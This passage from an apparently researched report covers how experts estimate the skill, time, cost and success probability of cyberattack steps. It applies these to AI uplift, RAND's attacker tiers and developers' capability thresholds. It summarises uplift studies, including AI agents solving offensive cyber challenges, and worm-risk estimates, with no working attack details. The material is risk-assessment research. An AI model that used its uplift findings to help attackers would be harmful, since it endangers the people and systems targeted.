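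Some evidence suggests that AI helps skilled people more. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which experienced teams gained considerably from AI agents and less skilled teams did worse. But only 120 teams used agents, compared with 958 that didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

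Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues soon followed up the RAND trial in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants with a 2025 chatbot had almost never solved the harder ones in eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real cyber knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

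Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, although they ran the agent themselves and didn't test it with novices. The challenges also had no active defenders, which they say future tests should include. If an agent does all the work, the assessor should use its skill in the formula instead of the attacker's, which gives a novice and an expert the same chance of success. An expert asked in 2025 about the minimum skill for these steps "with AI" could have given an answer that was right for chatbots but badly wrong for agents a few months later. The question therefore has to specify the AI system and how the attacker uses it.

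### Problems with a single skill level

Asking for the least skilled person who could succeed assumes that we can rank people from least to most skilled. A programmer who has never worked in a laboratory and a chemist who can't program can't be ranked this way. Common Criteria partly addresses this problem by scoring general expertise separately from knowledge of the target. It also has a "multiple experts" level for attacks that need expertise in very different fields, such as cryptography and tampering with hardware.

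Hands-on knowledge is particularly hard to rate. A technician who has done a procedure for years may call it easy because she no longer notices the small adjustments she makes. AISI finds that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, but a novice with an excellent protocol still has to carry it out. An assessor should therefore ask separately about the skill needed to plan a step and the skill needed to perform it.

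Attackers also work in teams. In the Common Criteria scheme, several "proficient" people still count as proficient and score 3 points, the same as one proficient person. That makes sense if the step needs an insight that none of them has. But if each of five people has an independent 20% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one does is 67%. The expert making the estimate needs to know how many people are on the team and what each can do.

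An attacker who can hire a specialist or buy a finished tool needs only enough skill to find a seller and use what she buys. Tools can also be free. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) separates finding an attack from carrying it out partly because someone may publish a script online. As with cost, the skill required may differ between the first attacker and the hundredth, so the assessor has to state which tools and services are available, and ask about their price separately.

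Ordered levels also can't be meaningfully multiplied, because their numbers show only their order. Suppose one pathway has two steps at level 2, and another has one step at level 1 and one at level 3. The products are 4 and 3, so the first pathway looks harder. If the same three levels were labeled 1, 2 and 5, the products would be 4 and 5, and the second would look harder. An assessor can say which step needs the highest level, but can't calculate a pathway's chance of success from levels alone. Adding points doesn't solve the problem either. Common Criteria cautions that several flaws which each seem hard to exploit may be easier to exploit in combination, and GlobalPlatform notes that the current schemes have "not really considered" multi-part attacks.

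### When a rough level is enough

Supporters of skill levels can reply that a precise number is little use if experts don't agree on it. A rough level that they all accept may be a better basis for a decision, especially a yes-or-no decision such as whether to release a model that might help novices. The change between the two RAND studies was large enough to see without an exact probability.

The malware pilot by Murray and colleagues shows that asking for a required skill level can avoid disagreement among experts, depending on how "could succeed" is defined. For the hardest task, each of the five experts put the criminal group's chance of success at either 38% or at least 70%. They would all agree that the group could succeed if that means at least a 10% chance. With a threshold of 50%, they would split three to two, and the answer would depend on the same disagreement that asking for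 a skill level was supposed to avoid.

A rough level can also miss real uplift. The pilot's experts estimated a rise from 25% to 30–35% with the AI models of the time, which would not have changed the answer under either definition of "could succeed".

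## Which of these quantities experts can judge well

An estimate of the quantity that best suits a decision is useless if experts can't judge that quantity. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the nine experts agreed far more closely about probabilities than about other quantities. This doesn't show that experts judge probabilities better, because they could agree and all be wrong, and answers that can't exceed 100% would be closer together in any case.

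### Nine experts with 50 estimates each

The experts all worked on the model of ransomware attacks on a small company. They made two rounds of 50 estimates and discussed their answers between rounds in a workshop run by superforecasters. They estimated the probability of success at each step, as well as quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of groups and the damage per attack.

Experts' estimates of these quantities moved further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the most capable AI models. But their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same from the easiest task to the hardest.

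Murray and colleagues asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same questions while it played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On average, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' answers, and none was more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the total added risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

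This gives an assessor who needs thousands of estimates a practical reason to ask for probabilities, since AI can apparently replace people on those questions. But the human experts and the AI saw the same baseline figures, and neither could go above 100%, so an AI that raised every baseline a little might also have come close to the human answers.

The human experts differed in how well they allowed for their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when her best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and her distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the group could be wrong.

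Some experts also seemed careless. One estimated a figure for the AI-assisted attacker that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks on a benchmark.

### How a ceiling narrows disagreement

Suppose a step has a 50% chance of success without AI, and no expert thinks AI makes it harder. Their estimates of its chance with AI must then lie between 50% and 100%. With nine experts, the standard deviation is largest relative to the mean when six answer 50% and three answer 100%, and it is still only about 35% of the mean. If they were instead estimating how many groups attack, from a baseline of 20, one expert could answer 30 and another 2,000.

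Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling could also explain why disagreement about probabilities didn't grow with harder tasks, since estimates have less room to differ as they approach 100%. In their earlier malware pilot, where the 25% baseline left plenty of room, disagreement about a probability did grow. The five experts were within 5 percentage points of each other on the easiest task and up to 37 points apart on the hardest.

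The same disagreement can look large or small depending on the unit. In each row below, one expert expects four times as many attempts as the other. The probabilities assume that every attempt has the same chance of success.

| Expected attempts | The same estimates as probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 5 | 80% and 20% | 60 points |
| 5 and 20 | 20% and 5% | 15 points |
| 20 and 80 | 5% and 1.25% | 3.75 points |

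In the last row, the experts seem to agree almost perfectly about the probability, but one expects the attacker to need 60 more attempts than the other. For a fair comparison, an assessor has to convert both sets of answers to the same unit before measuring how far apart they are.

A bigger problem is that the nine-expert study didn't include the main alternatives to probability. The number of groups and the damage per attack don't measure how hard a step is. Experts might be bad at guessing how many criminal groups exist, which few of them can observe, but good at estimating person-days, which many security testers do for a living. To find out, researchers would need to ask one panel for a step's probability of success and another for its person-days, and then watch people attempt the step.

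Quantities without an upper limit do have one real disadvantage. A calculation of expected harm needs the mean, which depends heavily on the highest value the expert considers possible. For these quantities, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose mean is

(a + 4m + b)/6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose two experts agree that a group most likely makes 10 attacks a year and makes at least one. If the first puts the maximum at 50, the mean is about 15. If the second puts it at 200, the mean is about 40. They agree completely about the typical group, but one mean is more than two and a half times the other because of a case that neither has probably ever seen.

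This affected the AI-simulated experts too. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which pulled the mean down. Murray and colleagues think this is partly why two of their nine models show less risk with the AI systems of the time than with no AI. Estimates of time and cost can also have a long upper tail. An assessor can avoid the tail's effect by asking for the median, but then needs another way to estimate the mean if she wants an expected total.

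The altered-estimate check run by Murray and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Their forewarned reviewer objected to all three false figures, but a reviewer who catches only half of all errors would catch all three one time in eight, and one who catches 37% would do so about one time in twenty. An assessor would also need to know how often Murray's reviewer objects to unaltered figures, because a reviewer who objects to every figure would also catch all three.

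A check by one reviewer can show that an informed reader finds the original figures more believable than badly altered ones. The originals could still be inaccurate, because the reviewer and the modellers may have read the same reports and picked up the same mistakes. All three false figures were probabilities, so the check didn't test whether he would spot a false number of person-days.

### Estimates compared with real attacks

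*Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) compares experts' estimates with what attackers achieved in Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise in which a 16-person team attacked the networks of six defending teams. Before the exercise, 15 participants estimated an attacker's chance of running code remotely on one of the defenders' machines in eight scenarios. The scenarios differed in whether the machine had a certain memory protection, whether the attacker had a user's access to the targeted service, and whether the available exploit was for a high- or medium-severity flaw.

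Only one of the eight scenarios could be checked against the exercise. In that scenario, the attacker had user access and an exploit for a high-severity flaw, and the machine lacked the memory protection. A formula fitted to the experts' answers gave an 80.5% chance of success. In the part of the networks that Holm and colleagues studied, the attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33%.

The experts agreed fairly well about this scenario, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points, compared with 22 to 30 points for the scenarios without user access. They also gave it their highest average confidence, 3.6 out of 5, although confidence hardly varied between scenarios. But their answers ranged from 50% to 99%, and all 15 were too high. That makes it hard to accept agreement as a sign of expertise, as Holm and colleagues do.

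The experts may have been less wrong than this suggests, because the survey didn't define an attack. Holm and colleagues counted attempts from network alarms, and treated alarms as one attempt if they came from the same attacker, targeted the same service and fell within 30 seconds. An expert might have pictured an attacker who adjusts an exploit and tries again several times. Four independent tries, each with a 33% chance of success, have an 80% chance of at least one success, which matches the experts' prediction. If everything the attackers did to a system counts as one attack, the success rate was 100%, because they got into every system at least once.

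The attackers also lacked user access to some of the services. For an attacker without access, the experts' formula gives 52%, which is much closer to what happened. Some of the error may therefore come from comparing the estimate with attacks that didn't meet its assumptions.

A single probability would have described these systems poorly, because the attackers succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts against the external firewall but in only 1 of 18 against another server. Holm and colleagues conclude that the survey left out important conditions. They asked the experts which conditions were missing, and the experts named five, with no two experts naming the same one.

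*So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts* (Holm and Sommestad, 2017) reports a later test of 1,223 attempts with ready-made exploits, chosen from the results of automated scans. Only eight attempts (0.7%) worked, all with the same exploit. Holm and Sommestad conclude that attacks on servers were still too complicated for novices who couldn't adjust their tools. An AI agent that makes those adjustments could remove much of that obstacle.

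The success rate in the exercise was about 50 times as high as in the later test. One clear difference among several was that the exercise had skilled attackers who could adapt. An expert who has to guess which rate the assessor means could be far off, even if she knows a lot about security.

### Giving more weight to better experts

Holm and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the more competent experts, but credentials are a poor way to identify them. The most accurate of the 15 experts had 13 years of experience and rated their own expertise at 3 out of 5, and many of the others had stronger credentials. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) similarly reports that competence in security improved ratings of the severity of software flaws, but experienced professionals had no clear advantage over students who specialised in security. This matters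 for skill levels too, because experts use the same kind of judgment to place steps on those scales.

Roger Cooke's classical method instead weights experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, an expert gives the three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. If she judges her uncertainty well, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two ranges between her values and 5% above her highest.

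Let pᵢ be the share that should fall in each of these four ranges, sᵢ the share that did, and N the number of questions. The method calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and then works out how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score. The table gives an invented example with ten questions.

| | Below lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest value | Calibration score |
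|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B meant her ranges to contain nine answers in ten, but they contained only four in ten. The method weights each expert by multiplying the calibration score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, which is higher for narrower ranges. To get the same weight as A, B would have to score more than 400 times as high on that measure, so the panel's combined estimate would be almost entirely A's.

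Researchers have used the method to estimate both probability and effort. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) combined experts' estimates for 24 scenarios. The expected success rate was between 15% and 67% for attacks on servers, depending on the defences, and between 43% and 67% for attacks on clients (the programs people run on their own machines). The 33% observed in the exercise falls within the range for servers, but that range is so wide that this only weakly supports the estimates.

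Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked how much effort a professional tester needs to find a previously unknown flaw in a software product. They covered 16 types of project, defined by which of four security measures were in place. According to the combined estimates, two weeks of testing give at least a 50% chance of finding a high-severity flaw in every type of project. For some types, an ordinary working week is enough for a 95% chance. In *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery*, Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad (2013) asked a similar question about companies' web applications, again with four security measures present or absent.

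Each answer in these studies combines an amount of effort with the chance of success at that effort, which makes it a point on the success curve. The assessor can test an answer by working out what it implies for a different amount of effort. If a tester is equally likely to find a flaw in every hour of work, a 95% chance of success within five working days implies a 50% chance within little more than one. An expert who finds that implausible can revise her estimate or explain why the chance isn't constant.

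Cooke's method works only if experts who do well on questions with known answers also do well on questions whose answers are unknown. An expert could be well calibrated about published statistics on software flaws but badly calibrated about what criminals will do with an AI model that doesn't exist yet, and the organisers have no answers to check her predictions about the criminals against. Weighting the experts also wouldn't have fixed the Baltic Cyber Shield survey if they understood "attack" differently.

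### How wording changes the estimate

An expert's answer can also depend on how the assessor words the question. Much of the evidence comes from software development. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik (2010) asked some software professionals how many hours a piece of work would take, and others how much of it they could finish in a given number of hours. Answers to the second question implied much less effort for the same work. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number the question mentions.

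A question about the probability of success within a deadline also mentions an amount of time, and an expert who reads "within four weeks" might take it as a hint that four weeks is a reasonable time for the step. The software experiments didn't test probabilities, so the effect may not carry over. An assessor can check by asking half the panel about a short deadline and the other half about a long one, then seeing whether the two sets of answers fit one plausible success curve.

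The unit also affects estimates. In a later experiment, Jørgensen found that software professionals gave lower estimates in work-hours than in workdays. An assessor who asked about one step in hours and another in days could therefore misidentify the bottleneck.

Estimates of uplift are safer if experts give the times with and without AI in the same unit. Suppose AI cuts a step from 10 days to 2, a factor of 5. If experts underestimate both times by 30%, they answer 7 days and 1.4 days, and the ratio is still 5. But if they estimate the unaided attacker's time in days and the AI-assisted attacker's time in hours, and underestimate only the second by 30%, they answer 10 days and the equivalent of 1.4 days. The uplift then looks like a factor of about 7.

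People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work took longer than planned, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. Observers who predicted how long other people would take weren't as optimistic. An expert who imagines doing the attacker's work herself may therefore be more likely to underestimate the time than one who imagines somebody else doing it. The assessor can reduce this underestimation by first asking how long the last few similar jobs took.

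If an expert underestimates the time with and without AI by the same proportion, the error doesn't change the uplift. But it matters a lot when an assessor compares the attacker's time with the defenders' response time. Suppose defenders need ten days to find an intruder, and an expert estimates that the intruder needs eight days to finish. If she is as optimistic as the students were, the intruder actually needs about 13 days, so the defenders have time to stop the attack.

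Asking about probabilities as counts instead of percentages can help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems such as finding the chance that someone with a positive test has a disease. People reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages, and in 46% when they used counts such as "10 out of every 1,000". The participants already had all the numbers they needed, so the result doesn't show that experts estimate unknown probabilities more accurately as counts.

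But counts make some questions clearer. SaferAI's experts must assume that the attacker has already completed the previous step, which is easy to forget. Asking "Of 100 groups that have already got into the network, how many would reach the backups?" makes the assumption hard to miss. It also makes clear that the expert should average over groups with different abilities instead of picturing one typical group.

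### Checking the estimates later

Researchers learn less from comparing a predicted probability with a measured success rate when few people succeed. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with AI assistance and the rest with only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the whole series.

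If four out of 77 people succeed, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The trial would be consistent with both an expert's prediction of 2% and another's of 12%. If a panel predicted that AI would double the completion rate from 6% to 12%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level. They would need only about 90 per group to detect a rise from 50% to 70%.

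Researchers can therefore check estimates for a single step more easily than for a whole pathway, if the step isn't too hard. In the laboratory trial, the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Someone who looked only at the completion rates might think AI had made the novices slightly worse.

Estimates of how long the whole series takes would have been even harder to check, because only about nine people finished. For those who ran out of time, we know only that they needed longer. The completion rate, by contrast, uses all 153 participants. But if nearly everyone could finish, time would be the better measure, because both completion rates would be close to 100%.

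Security testers can check person-day estimates against their own jobs, but only for legal work. As Murray and colleagues point out, attackers publish very little, and victims can report only the attacks they detect. Experts therefore get almost no feedback on their estimates about criminals, whichever quantity they use.

Minimum skill may be the hardest quantity to check, because the claim that novices can't complete a step covers every novice. If 20 novices try and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, which would mean about 140 successes if 1,000 novices tried.

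## How each quantity connects to attacker tiers and risk thresholds

Developers and governments usually want to know how hard a step is so they can judge which attackers can complete it and whether AI changes that enough to require stronger safeguards. Estimates of time and cost help show which attackers can complete a step, because analysts already sort attackers by how much time and money they have. Whether stronger safeguards are needed often depends on how much harm would follow, and calculating that requires probabilities.

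### RAND's five tiers

The attacker tiers in SaferAI's models come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced them to work out how well AI companies must protect their models from theft. Each tier describes an operation by its "operational capacity", or OC. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tiers to the theft of research ideas. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, uses a small survey to estimate how many attackers can reach each tier but no higher.

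| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
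| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The US, China and Russia | About 5 |

The tiers also differ in infrastructure. An OC1 attacker starts with none, while OC4 and OC5 attackers can use state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications. When a group capable of operating at a higher tier carries out untargeted or low-priority attacks, RAND counts those attacks as OC2.

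RAND acknowledges that putting so many factors on one scale is a simplification. OC3, for example, includes disgruntled employees, who have much less money and expertise than a criminal gang but already have access to the organisation. Getting into the network might cost the gang $50,000 and the employee nothing.

### Comparing a step with each tier's budget

Step B in the earlier three-step example takes 20 weeks and costs $50,000 on average. OC1 and OC2 attackers have too little time and money for it. An OC3 group has plenty of money, and enough time if "several months" means at least five. OC4 and OC5 attackers have more than enough of both. The assessor can conclude that lone hackers lack the resources for this step but organised criminals have them.

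If AI reduced the step to four weeks and $8,000, it would fall within the OC2 limits. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, the number of attackers with enough time and money for it would rise about ninetyfold. If AI reduced only the cost, OC2 attackers would still run out of time, so the assessor needs estimates of both time and cost. An $8,000 step would also leave an OC2 attacker only $2,000 for the rest of the operation.

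An estimate of minimum skill maps to a tier more directly than estimates of time and money do, but it can indicate a different tier. Step B requires only general training, so a lone hacker (OC2) has enough skill for it, but the time and money it takes require a gang. An attacker has to meet all three requirements, so the highest of the three tiers applies.

The comparison also depends on whether wages come out of the budget, which RAND's definitions leave unclear. At the $500,000 salary used in the DeepMind survey, OC4's 100 people would cost $50 million for the year, five times the tier's whole budget. Suppose a step takes 25 person-days and requires no purchases. A lone hacker with five free weeks could do it without spending anything, but counting wages at that salary would put its cost at $50,000, which seems to rule out an OC2 attacker. It is safer to compare person-days with the tier's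 people and time, and only purchases with its budget.

RAND also warns that states develop tools once and use them many times. An expert who includes the full cost of developing the tools for a step will therefore overestimate what one more attack costs an OC4 or OC5 attacker.

### Asking for a probability for each tier

A probability of success can be linked to attacker tiers only if the assessor asks for a separate estimate for each tier. In a similar exercise, RAND's experts scored the feasibility of 38 ways of attacking an AI company from 1 (low) to 5 (high), with a separate score for each tier. They agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

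The scores roughly represent the chance that one operation succeeds, but they also reflect whether the attacker would be willing to attempt it given the cost and risk. A method could score low because it rarely works or because few attackers would try it. Each score is for the most capable attacker in the tier, so it may be too high for a typical one.

The attacker's tier hardly matters for some steps. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks rely on the defenders' mistakes.

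For steps where the tier does matter, a success curve for each tier avoids a sharp division between attackers who can and can't complete the step. Each attempt at step B takes two weeks, costs $5,000 and has a 10% chance of success. The table assumes attackers make one attempt at a time and spend everything on this step. In the table, "several weeks" means six weeks, "several months" means six months and "years" means three years.

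| Tier | Attempts the budget allows | Attempts the time allows | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| OC2 | 2 | 3 | 19% |
| OC3 | 200 | 13 | 75% |
| OC4 | 2,000 | 26 | 94% |
| OC5 | 200,000 | 78 | More than 99.9% |

The budget comparison implied that OC2 attackers couldn't afford the step, but almost one in five of them would succeed. It also implied that OC3 groups could complete the step, but a quarter of them would fail. If one in 1,000 attackers in each tier tried the step, between two and 19 OC2 attackers would succeed, compared with less than one OC3 group on average. Almost all the successes would therefore come from OC2.

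The curves also show which kind of AI assistance would help each tier. Halving the cost of an attempt would let an OC2 attacker make three attempts instead of two, which raises the chance of success to 27%. It wouldn't help an OC3 group, which already has more money than it can use. Halving the length of an attempt would raise the OC3 group's chance to 94% but leave the OC2 attacker's at 19%. An assessor who compared only expected costs with budgets would miss the OC2 attacker's gain from cheaper attempts, because the expected cost would still be $25,000, above the $10,000 budget.

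In practice, more skilled attackers would probably have a higher chance of success per attempt, and a large team could make several attempts at once. The experts would have to estimate these differences. Three points on each curve, for five tiers and ten steps, with and without AI, come to 300 estimates. An assessor could reduce that to 120 by asking only about the two tiers closest to the boundary.

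### When a tier has the budget but will probably fail

Halstead and Righetti used both approaches on the same step. They studied worms, malicious programs that spread between computers on their own, and focused on those that destroy data. They identified the bottleneck as developing an "elite exploit". Such an exploit gives an attacker extensive control over widely used systems without the victim doing anything.

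They estimated that such an exploit costs between $100,000 and $1 million to develop. That is well beyond the OC1 and OC2 budgets, but they judged that OC3 groups could probably afford it. They then estimated the chance that an attacker in each tier could develop one with 12 months of effort, and surveyed four cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters. The last column gives Halstead and Righetti's estimates for the other work needed to make a worm, assuming the attacker already has the exploit.

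| Tier | Exploit: Halstead and Righetti | Exploit: median expert | Exploit: median superforecaster | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| OC2 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% |
| OC3 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% |
| OC4 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% |
| OC5 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% |

Although OC3 groups have the budget, Halstead and Righetti give them only a 6% chance. One reason is that states pay millions of dollars for these exploits, which suggests that the exploits are hard even for states to develop. The cost estimate may also be too low. It is based on an exploit that the US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year developing, and Halstead and Righetti note that the estimate may leave out earlier failed attempts.

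The estimates differ most for OC3 and OC4, the tiers where a decision is most likely to depend on them. Some experts gave OC4 attackers a 1–5% chance, while several others put it above 50%.

The 6% could mean that 6% of OC3 groups can develop the exploit, in which case between six and 60 groups can already do it. But Halstead and Righetti assume, for simplicity, that all attackers in a tier are equally capable. The 6% would then mean a 6% chance that every OC3 group can do it and a 94% chance that none can. An assessor who wants to multiply the figure by the number of groups needs to know which meaning the experts intended.

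### What the developers' thresholds measure

AI developers set capability thresholds, the levels of AI capability at which their policies require stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares these with risk thresholds, which limit the probability or severity of harm. Risk thresholds measure risk directly, but they are hard to apply reliably because future harm is uncertain. Capability thresholds are easier to measure, and developers use them most often for cyber risk.

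According to the Forum, developers' cyber thresholds typically cover AI that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks without human intervention. The Forum describes the first case as a meaningful reduction in the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need, so estimates of skill, cost or time could each be relevant. However, it acknowledges that developers haven't agreed how large a reduction counts as significant.

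Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of three developers' cyber thresholds in July 2026.

| Developer and policy | Wording | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | How much help attackers get |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention" | What the AI can do alone |
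| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm follows |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | How much help attackers get, without a fixed amount |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | No cyber threshold | Nothing |

Estimates of effort and time fit OpenAI's High threshold best, because automation mainly lets attackers do more with the same staff. For the Critical threshold, the AI's reliability matters most, and the attacker's skill hardly matters. Google DeepMind's threshold requires an estimate of harm, so even an accurate estimate of a step isn't enough to determine whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that its exact threshold was not yet clear, then dropped the category in version 3.0.

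Unlike these thresholds, Amazon's specifies a type of attacker. The Forum quotes it as applying to material uplift for a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. To apply it, an assessor could ask experts to estimate the minimum skill required, or the probability that such a person succeeds with and without AI.

The differences in wording can lead to different decisions about the same model. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. For example, an AI might automate the discovery of software flaws but also help defenders fix most of them before anyone attacks. It would have removed a bottleneck without adding much expected harm.

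Developers focus on low-skilled attackers, and the Forum notes that developers' policies generally don't set thresholds for help to highly skilled groups, although those groups may be able to do the most damage.

### From a step to expected damage

A risk threshold might limit expected damage to $1 billion a year. To check a model against that limit, an assessor needs all four factors in SaferAI's calculation: the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per success.

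Suppose attackers make the following attempts each year without AI. The chance of success is for the whole attack.

| Attackers | Attacks a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hackers (OC2) | 50 | 1% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Criminal groups (OC3) | 5 | 20% | $50 million | $50 million |

An AI that raised the lone hackers' chance of success to 10% would increase expected damage by $4.5 million. One that raised the criminal groups' chance to 25% would increase it by $12.5 million. A capability threshold for help to unskilled attackers would probably flag the first AI, because it makes them ten times as likely to succeed. A risk threshold would flag the second. If lone hackers made 5,000 attacks instead of 50, the first AI would add far more expected damage than the second.

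Anterola and colleagues simplify their cyber model by using success probabilities that don't depend on the attacker's tier. An assessor who used one probability for both groups in this example couldn't tell whether AI was helping the lone hackers or the criminal groups.

Expected damage also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the damage that AI adds by a factor that depends on who has access. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's service, lower if only approved users have access, and can be higher than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. A capability that is acceptable under one form of release can therefore be unacceptable under another. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for these factors, like the other inputs to their calculation, as illustrative assumptions.

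A limit on total damage is hard to apply because existing damage is so uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised every attacker's chance of success from 20% to 20.04% and nothing else changed, the $500 billion would rise by $1 billion. No expert panel could reliably detect such a small change. The limit would have to be much higher than $1 billion, or cover only a narrow type of attack.

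The limit must also be defined either per year or per incident. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, counts more than $1 billion of damage from one incident as catastrophic. A hundred attacks in one year that each cause $20 million of damage would exceed a $1 billion annual limit without meeting that definition. There is also no agreement on the amount. Halstead and Righetti contrast SB 53's figure with OpenAI's policy, which tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage. They leave for future work the question of how much risk is acceptable.

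### Counting how many more people can complete a step

One way to connect capability thresholds with risk thresholds is to estimate how many more people could complete a step with AI. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 example from Luca Righetti, who supposed that AI raised the share of STEM undergraduates who could complete a difficult biological task by 10 percentage points. He then estimated how much this would increase the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

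This unit specifies who gets help and how much, and an assessor can convert it into an estimate of harm. Suppose a million people have the relevant training, and one in a million would attempt an attack in a given year. A rise of 10 percentage points adds 0.1 capable attackers a year on average. If 5% of those attackers would complete the rest of the pathway, AI adds an average of one successful attack every 200 years.

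Among one million people, AI adds 100,000 capable people whether it raises the capable share from 2% to 12% or from 40% to 50%. As multiples, these rises are sixfold and 1.25-fold. A rise in percentage points therefore suits a limit on added harm, because the assessor doesn't need to know the original share.

Researchers can also measure this rise in an uplift study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, they would need about 140 people in each group, or about 390 for a rise from 45% to 55%. But student volunteers may differ from people who would attempt an attack, and researchers would have to set a deadline.

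In their worm report, Halstead and Righetti include the deadline by asking what would happen if AI enabled 25% of OC2 attackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. This gives one point on the success curve for one tier, although three months is longer than the "several weeks" in RAND's definition of an OC2 operation. With 10,000 to 100,000 OC2 attackers, 2,500 to 25,000 people could then develop such exploits.

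Halstead and Righetti estimate the resulting harm by multiplying three factors for each tier: the probability that an attacker is capable, the probability that at least one attacker is willing, and the damage. If pᵢ is the chance that tier i launches a major worm in a given year, the chance that at least one tier does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI with this capability would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm, assuming anyone could download the model and it had no safeguards. They also asked respondents directly for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. With this capability available, the median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold to 15%. They treat all these figures as order-of-magnitude guides because few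 people took part and the evidence is fragmentary.

The model has no separate factor for the number of attackers, and Halstead and Righetti say in retrospect that including one might have been better. Suppose ten OC2 attackers are willing to release a worm, and each has an independent 25% chance of being able to develop the exploit. The chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. An assessor who multiplied the 25% by the near-certainty that somebody is willing would get about 25%.

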